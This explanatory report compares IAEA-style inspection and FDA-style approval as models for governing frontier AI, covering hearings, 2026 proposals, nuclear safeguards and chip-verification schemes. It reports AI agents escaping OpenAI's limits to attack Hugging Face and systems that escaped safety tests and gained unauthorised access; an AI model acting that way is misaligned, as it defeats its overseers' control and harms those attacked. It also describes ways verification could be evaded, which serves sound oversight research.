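# Whether AI governance should follow the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Food and Drug Administration

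## The two agencies and how they entered the AI debate

People who want stricter control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often point to one of two agencies as a model. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an international organisation in Vienna that checks whether states are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. The other is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a national regulator that decides whether companies may sell medicines and medical devices in the United States. Both comparisons became common in the spring of 2023, and prominent people made both again in 2026.

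### What the agencies are

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and it was founded in 1957. Governments wanted help with nuclear power, medicine and research, and some assurance that the help would not be used to make bombs. The agency's Statute therefore gives it a duty to spread the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology and a duty to check how states use it. Most of the checking now rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Every party to that treaty except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA verify the promise. The agency had 176 member states in mid-2023, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors compare what a government has declared with what they find, and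 its governing board decides whether the government has broken its undertakings. The board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine anyone or shut down a reactor.

The FDA is older, and disasters shaped it. In 1906 the US Congress gave federal officials power over adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs, but companies could still sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a firm sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and about 100 people died. The next year Congress made firms submit evidence of safety to the FDA before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required firms to show that a drug works. It added requirements for medical devices in 1976. The FDA oversees companies, including foreign ones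 that want to sell in the United States, and it decides product by product. For a new drug, its reviewers judge whether the benefits for a stated use outweigh the risks. Selling a new drug without this approval breaks federal law.

### What there is to regulate in AI

In AI, the counterpart of the reactor or the pill is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the program on very large amounts of data. Developers measure the computing power this takes, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually need a great deal of compute, so many proposals for regulation apply a rule only above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP.

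Once a model exists, its developer can use it privately or release it in one of two ways. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which allows it to restrict or withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Comparisons with nuclear inspection and drug review arise from dangers beyond wrong answers and offensive text. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help attackers or carry out attacks on its own. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an attack of the second kind, in which AI agents that had escaped the limits OpenAI set for them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A model could also help someone make a new biological agent. Loss of control means that a system pursues something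 its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors, could leave less time to deal with these dangers. The likelihood of the worst outcomes is disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, sees a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told an interviewer that this figure has no basis in science.

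### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Both analogies came up on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Much of the questioning concerned elections, copyright and local news. But Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, and their answers, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, contain in brief most of the arguments in the later debate.

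Marcus's first proposal was a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. If a company is going to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." His second was an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that the FDA model appealed to him because the developer has to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders have to examine it.

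Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild, and independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to set the threshold, Altman said that one based on compute would be easiest but one based on capabilities would be more accurate. He gave the ability to help create novel biological agents as an example of such a capability. He also told Hirono that the licence was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023.

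The IAEA came up after Senator Dick Durbin observed that even a very good American agency would have no power over AI from abroad. Altman agreed that an effective system needed global reach, conceded that this sounded naive, and named the IAEA as the precedent. He argued that it was practical because few companies can make the necessary chips, and the United States could use its power over those companies to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

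Associated Press (2023) reported that Altman cited the IAEA and Marcus the FDA. Both did, but their positions were closer than this suggests. The domestic licence Altman proposed resembles what the FDA does more than anything the IAEA does, while Marcus also wanted an international agency for AI and suggested a neutral research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Montgomery disagreed with both and opposed any new agency. IBM wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Hirono doubted that this would be enough, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud.

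### The analogies spread, and meet resistance

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders put the nuclear comparison in writing. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that systems far beyond human ability would eventually need "something like an IAEA". For any project above a threshold of capability or compute, an international authority would have the power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, national governments could follow, and the international body would come last. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

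The powers OpenAI listed only loosely match the IAEA's. The IAEA carries out inspections, but it cannot hold back a product that fails a safety test, as the FDA can. Even in its own field, it publishes safety standards for nuclear plants while national regulators license them. OpenAI had described an international FDA that could also carry out inspections, which is considerably more power than governments have ever granted the IAEA.

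On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today". He added that only the UN's 193 member states could create one, VOA reported. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, also supported the idea. Others were less sure because of the agency's record. Quartz noted that North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left twenty years later amid a conflict over inspections, and that the agency's director general complained in 2019 that it was struggling to keep up with its inspections.

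The fullest early reply came from Chatham House, a London policy institute. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) rated the IAEA's record highly, except for its safeguards work in Iraq in the late 1980s. They objected that its methods depend on physics. A bomb needs plutonium, highly enriched uranium or other special materials, which are scarce and leave measurable traces. Inspectors can therefore find a hidden programme from tiny residues, and a state that cannot get the material cannot build the weapon. AI is general-purpose software, and open publication makes it even harder to contain. They also argued that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the catastrophic risk of nuclear weapons before anyone designed the IAEA.

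Afina and Lewis preferred something like the FDA for the release of AI products, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they recommended a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science but does not carry out inspections.

Their argument from physics is stronger against controlling finished models than against controlling training. They acknowledged that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, and Altman had wanted to impose controls at that stage. The argument also somewhat weakens the case for their own preference, because if copies of an open-weight model cross borders freely, a national approval office has trouble containing them too. The remark about evidence dates from 2023, and by September 2026 heads of government were signing a list of incidents.

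### The calls of 2026

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He suggested that countries might need a body similar to the IAEA for "international coordination of AI", one that could react quickly to new developments, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. "Coordination" is weaker than the inspections and limits on deployment in the 2023 post. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the summit's agenda had moved from safety towards adoption and development, and that Washington, though willing to endorse a voluntary declaration, opposed formal structures for governing AI globally.

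Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, came out against global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). Парламентская газета, a Russian parliamentary newspaper, described his position in the same interview more mildly, as scepticism (*Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is difficult to control, much the same reason Afina and Lewis gave (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, October 2026).

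Other governments were more willing. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, joined the European Commission in a statement on frontier models. They wrote that capable systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, with outside experts assessing the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The testing requirement resembles the FDA's approach, while the proposed body resembles the IAEA. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and an inspectorate without the first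 two would miss the most important companies.

Two weeks later Hinton made the best-known call for the drug model. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported it for American business readers as a wish for an "FDA-style approval system". On a podcast broadcast on 6 October, Hinton argued that a drug maker has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much. 凤凰网's Chinese account of the podcast, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), adds Hinton's guess that only a year or two remained before matters got much worse, since people were already using AI to improve AI. Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), says Hinton had taken up the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. He did not want to stop development, but he wanted companies to carry the burden of proof. At present they release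 a model and the public finds out what is wrong with it.

On 13 October Hinton also signed an open letter with fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other scientists. Constantin reported that the signatories asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to keep a record of containment failures. Hinton had therefore called for both a national gatekeeper and an international body within eight days.

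### Two different questions

The IAEA checks whether a state is keeping its promise not to divert nuclear material to weapons, while the FDA decides whether a firm's product is safe and effective enough to sell. An IAEA finding that a country has diverted no plutonium doesn't establish that its reactors are safe, and FDA approval of a vaccine is no evidence about a secret weapons laboratory in another country. The nuclear field also separates these two jobs. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham's example of licensing was not the IAEA but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides who may build and run an American power plant.

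AI agencies modeled on the IAEA and the FDA would miss different cases. If a government trained a model for its own military hackers, a product regulator like the FDA would never see an application, because nothing would be sold. If a company released a chatbot that gave amateurs useful help with dangerous pathogens, the release might do serious harm, but an inspectorate like the IAEA would have no breach to report unless the company's government had promised other governments to prevent such releases. No treaty currently contains such a promise, and an AI counterpart to the IAEA would need one before its inspectors had anything to verify. An AI counterpart to the FDA would need only a national law, though its authority would cover only that country's market.

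## How the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. IAEA inspectors look for diversion, the unreported removal of declared material from peaceful use.

The IAEA cannot inspect a country that has not agreed to inspection. Under its Statute, it applies safeguards to material and equipment it has helped to supply, and otherwise when a state or group of states asks.

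### What a state declares

A government first reports its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, full controls start once uranium or thorium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The ordinary agreement does not cover ore in a mine. The agency can exempt very small amounts, such as a few grams in a measuring instrument, and end safeguards on material that a plant has consumed or diluted beyond recovery.

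A larger exception covers military uses that the treaty does not forbid, mainly naval propulsion. A state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, but it must first agree on an arrangement with the agency and promise not to use the material in weapons while inspectors cannot see it.

A state must give the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build or authorise it, and fuller details before any nuclear material arrives. A standard questionnaire asks for the layout, the quantity and flow of material, and the operator's accounting procedures. Agency staff use the answers to divide the plant into accounting zones called material balance areas, choose where to take measurements, and list the equipment the plant could not run without. Madden (2026), writing in *Viewpoint* as an evaluator in the agency's safeguards department,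 argues that early disclosure also helps the builder, because changing a finished plant to suit inspectors is expensive.

Once the plant is running, its operator records every receipt, shipment and change in stock, and a national authority sends reports to the IAEA. Most of the data therefore come from the country under inspection, and much of the inspectors' work is checking whether those data are true.

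### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot chase every gram, so the agency has set a unit of concern for each material. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for what a state would lose in processing. The agency pairs it with a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a bomb. The glossary gives these values:

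| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the necessary workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

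Conversion times determine how often inspectors need to look. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the agency may accept a longer detection time where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The usual goals for other materials are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. By the agency's estimates, a well-prepared state that diverted highly enriched uranium metal could finish the weapon components in less than the month allowed for detection.

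Critics also think the quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, although the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. This would be very expensive for an agency that is chronically short of money, so the number has become a political as well as a technical matter among member states.

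### Counting, weighing and sampling

At an ordinary nuclear power station, fuel comes in assemblies, long bundles of rods that inspectors can count. They compare the count with the operator's records and with the reports sent to the IAEA. Counting would not reveal a dummy assembly put in place of a real one, so inspectors also test items with radiation detectors. They use statistics to decide how many to test. The glossary gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50 per cent chance of finding a gross defect, meaning an item from which most or all of the material is missing.

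The chance of detection rises above one in two over repeated inspections, because a state that has removed fuel has to get past every later inspection too. If inspections were independent and had the same odds, a defect would escape four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the safeguards department's mission in similar terms, as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection".

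Some plants handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, including enrichment plants, fuel factories, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. At these plants, inspectors weigh containers, measure volumes and send samples to laboratories. They compare their measurements with the operator's, because an operator could hide a theft by overstating what it shipped or understating what it received. An operator could also borrow material from another site during an inspection, which is one reason for the agency to look at all of a country's facilities together.

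### The material balance

For these bulk plants the central calculation is an equation that any warehouse manager would recognise:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken any material, the balance would be zero. In a real plant it almost never is, because scales drift, samples differ slightly from the batch they came from, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. A positive balance is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a balance near zero does not rule out a theft smaller than the measurement error.

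Suppose that a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and that the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of that amount, or 80 kg. Even with no theft, the yearly balance would vary around zero, falling within 80 kg of it about two thirds of the time.

The agency then has to decide how large a balance should trigger an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is missing, and measurement errors follow a bell curve, it must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is equally likely to push the result above or below the threshold. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. That makes it about 3.3 standard deviations in total, or roughly 260 kg, which is 33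 significant quantities.

By the same arithmetic, the theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. At this level of precision, yearly accounts could reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity only in a plant that handles no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

Real plants may measure better or worse than this hypothetical one, but the problem is real. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, cites a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants.

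More frequent balances help inspectors detect sudden losses. If the plant in the example calculated a balance every month and the error stayed at 1 per cent, each balance would cover about 667 kg, with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg. Inspectors could then expect to detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg within weeks.

A slow theft, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, is harder to detect because it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Eight kilograms spread over twelve months is less than 0.7 kg a month, far less than the measurement error. If the monthly errors are independent, some cancel out when the results are added up, and the detectable yearly loss falls to about 76 kg, still more than nine significant quantities. Errors that all come from the same badly calibrated scale don't cancel, and the figure then returns to 260 kg.

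### Seals and cameras

Inspectors therefore need evidence that does not depend on weighing. After measuring a container of plutonium, they can close it with a numbered seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. At the next visit, they check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras record movements around storage ponds and along possible exit routes. Some equipment sends its data straight to the agency. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) mentions new procedures for routine remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and a double system of containment and surveillance at a dry store for nuclear material in Brazil.

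These devices leave far fewer ways to remove material without leaving a sign. They work less well inside a running chemical plant, where plutonium flows through tanks and pipes that nobody can seal, so inspectors still need the material balance there. The devices also depend on continued access. If inspectors cannot return, they learn nothing from an intact seal and may not discover a broken one for months. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that when the IAEA was negotiating a return to Iran in June 2026, its director general said the first goal of a visit would be to find out whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

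### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The checks described so far cover only material and buildings that a state has declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights of access in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had installed electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya and was developing centrifuges elsewhere. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the IAEA's inspectors had not entered. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to recover highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel, but the war stopped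 Iraq before it had extracted any.

The inspectors had counted the fuel accurately and were checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but they had few means of finding out whether it was complete. The standard agreement confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it would have needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and at that time it made little use of satellite images or outside intelligence.

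In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2 in response to the discovery of undeclared material and activities in "some States", according to its glossary. Staff separated the measures that existing agreements permitted from those that needed new legal authority. The second group led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign.

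A state with a protocol in force must declare much more to the agency, including its uranium mines, material not yet pure enough for ordinary safeguards, fuel-cycle research, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places outside the agreed inspection points. They can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for particles of enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

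The agency uses this right sparingly. It made 149 such visits in 2019, out of almost 3,000 verifications. A protocol would have allowed inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. But it does not let them search a country at will, and they still need a lead to find a hidden plant at an unknown site. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, 47 had no protocol in force, some because they had declined to sign one and others because they had not finished ratifying it.

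### From inspections to a yearly conclusion

In Vienna, specialists evaluate each country as a whole. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, they identify the technically plausible routes by which it could obtain one significant quantity in a form suitable for a weapon. For example, it could divert spent fuel, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The specialists estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term, or long term (five years or more). Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material receive the most inspection.

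This analysis excludes a government's intentions, so a friendly country with a large enrichment plant gets more attention than a hostile one with a single small reactor. This makes it easier for the agency to defend unequal treatment as impartial. The agency has been refining the method since 2019 and by mid-2025 had applied the new version to 45 countries. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

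Every year the agency draws a conclusion for each state that it can properly evaluate. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the evaluators must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or hid material or activities anywhere in the country. Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can qualify. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 were as follows:

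| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
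| Comprehensive agreement with an old-style small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer (the five recognised nuclear powers) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

The agency thus gave its full assurance for fewer than half of the 190 states. For another 92, it confirmed only that the nuclear material they had declared remained in peaceful use, roughly the assurance it could have given about Iraq in 1990. Even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of a secret programme, so its value depends on how thoroughly they could search.

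States still have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, because the agency can then inspect them less. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year running in the agency's report on 2025, and that this allows a lighter combination of inspections there.

The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material, as far as anyone knows. Since 1974 such countries have been able to sign a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended their duty to submit an initial inventory and the agency's right to inspect them. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors called this a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state has to accept the change, and 13 had not done so by mid-2025.

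A country's refusal to cooperate also limits what the IAEA can conclude. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that, without declarations and access to the damaged sites, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. By October it had reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

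### The nuclear powers

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept safeguards by choice, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep their weapons. Under its voluntary offer, each country lets inspectors visit selected civilian facilities but may withdraw material from safeguards. The inspections provide some experience and a gesture of fairness, but they cannot show how much weapons material these countries are making. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the agency checks only the reactors, materials and equipment named in their agreements.

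The treaty's drafters accepted this inequality because the five nuclear-weapon states had already tested bombs and would not have given them up. The inequality would matter more in an AI agency because the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. Copying the nuclear arrangement exactly would impose the fewest duties on the two governments whose companies most need watching.

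### Inspectors, money and workload

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Madden reports that the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states by July 2026.

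The number of verifications has changed little in recent years. The IAEA carried out 2,856 in 2020, when inspectors had to spend 2,362 days in pandemic quarantine, and 3,136 in 2023. Its purchases of satellite images have grown much faster, from 1,264 in 2020 to 1,768 in 2023 and over 2,800 in 2025. This growth fits the lesson of Iraq, since images can cover places that no government has declared.

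A small staff does this work. An IAEA brochure lists more than 275 inspectors, who together spend over 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the number as 350. The inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, averaging a little over two verifications per site each year. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* reports 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 2022, much of it plutonium in spent fuel.

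In 2020 the safeguards department employed 875 people and had a regular budget of 145 million euros, plus 27 million from donors. The entire IAEA, which also works on nuclear safety and technical assistance, has about 2,500 employees and a budget of 384 million euros, according to heise online. Madden reports that the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, considers the department's working conditions more "financially strained than ever before", and its workload is growing as more countries plan nuclear power.

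The regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements to the methods depend heavily on donations of money, equipment and expertise. In January 2026 the agency listed the abilities for which it most needed outside support, including a better way to tell whether someone has removed part of the material from a spent fuel assembly, and more effective safeguards at enrichment plants. The agency's regular supporters include the United States, Russia and China.

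## What IAEA-style safeguards on AI chips and training would involve

Most proposals for nuclear-style inspection of AI begin with the advanced chips that do the computing, because inspectors could count them as IAEA inspectors count physical material. Most of what goes into an AI model is information, which anyone can copy.

### Chips as the accountable material

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes a supply chain with very few companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

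The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and analysts use as a unit of measurement, cost about $34,000 at launch. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a site with tens of thousands of them needs tens of megawatts and a lot of cooling equipment. An AI agency could start with the few factories that make the chips and the large data centers that house them, which are easy to spot.

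AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls this concentration temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. Huawei already has its own manufacturing chain, which Epoch AI estimates supplied roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers the chain unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Even so, an agency could not count Huawei's output without China's consent.

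Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Each one is a separate item that can carry a serial number, so a complete register could match the physical stock exactly, which a plutonium plant's accounts almost never do. But inspectors would have to check what each chip was doing as well as where it was, because a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, whereas plutonium has to leave its declared store before anyone can make a bomb from it.

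### Registering chips and declaring data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, and seven included on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a registry would work. Owners and data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where they are, and every sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building, and production would stop at any factory the inspectors could not track.

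The IAEA compares one site's shipping records with another's receipts, and chip inspectors could do the same. Customs data already show roughly how this would work. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If both countries' records included serial numbers, investigators could also see which chips had gone missing and who had last owned them.

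Chips already in use are a harder problem. Governments would declare them on joining, as they declare nuclear material, but other governments would want to check those declarations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. They expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

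The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. A register of chip owners would list xAI for that data centre, even though Anthropic did the training. Some proposals therefore require cloud companies to identify their customers and report what they use.

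### Evidence of what a training run did

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, set out an early and influential scheme for checking how developers use their chips. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would later read the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced them.

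To test the answer, inspectors could rerun a short stretch of the training from one saved version of the weights and check whether it produced the next. Rerunning 1 per cent of a run takes about 1 per cent of its compute, so they would not have to repeat the whole run. If a developer had used the chips for an undeclared run, some snapshots would not match any record. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply, because a developer with enough untracked chips could avoid the whole system.

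Later proposals add tamper-proof cameras, meters for power and network traffic, and firmware that stops a chip from working unless an authority renews its licence. Cameras, meters and human inspectors are available now, but tools that would let a chip report on itself reliably without revealing the owner's secrets need more work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) acknowledges that a state could attack such tools by extracting cryptographic keys from the hardware or flipping bits with a laser. Scher and Thiergart consider chips that can run a finished model but not train a new one. Some existing designs are poor at training but may need further changes to be useless for it.

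In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted a neutral way to verify a slowdown because none could credibly slow down alone.

The 2026 AI Frontiers essay argues that governments do not need to wait for better chips. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code, experiment logs and records of compute use, most of which the companies already keep for their own purposes. They could also question staff and examine the hardware. The essay's precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, so its proposal is closer to arms control between two rivals than to inspection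 by the IAEA's international staff.

Inspectors with this access would have a good chance of catching a large forbidden training run at a company they were watching. They would learn little about undeclared laboratories, which the essay relies on chip tracking to rule out. If inspectors could not establish what a declared site was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have its operator switch off the power, which inspectors could verify with very little technology.

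### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools in a complete draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

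The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Companies could continue to run existing models.

These limits are so strict that it would be illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) again. Neither model was at the frontier even in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so the threshold is a cautious guess that the parties could revise. The IAEA's significant quantities have a firmer basis in the physics of a chain reaction, although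 critics dispute the figures.

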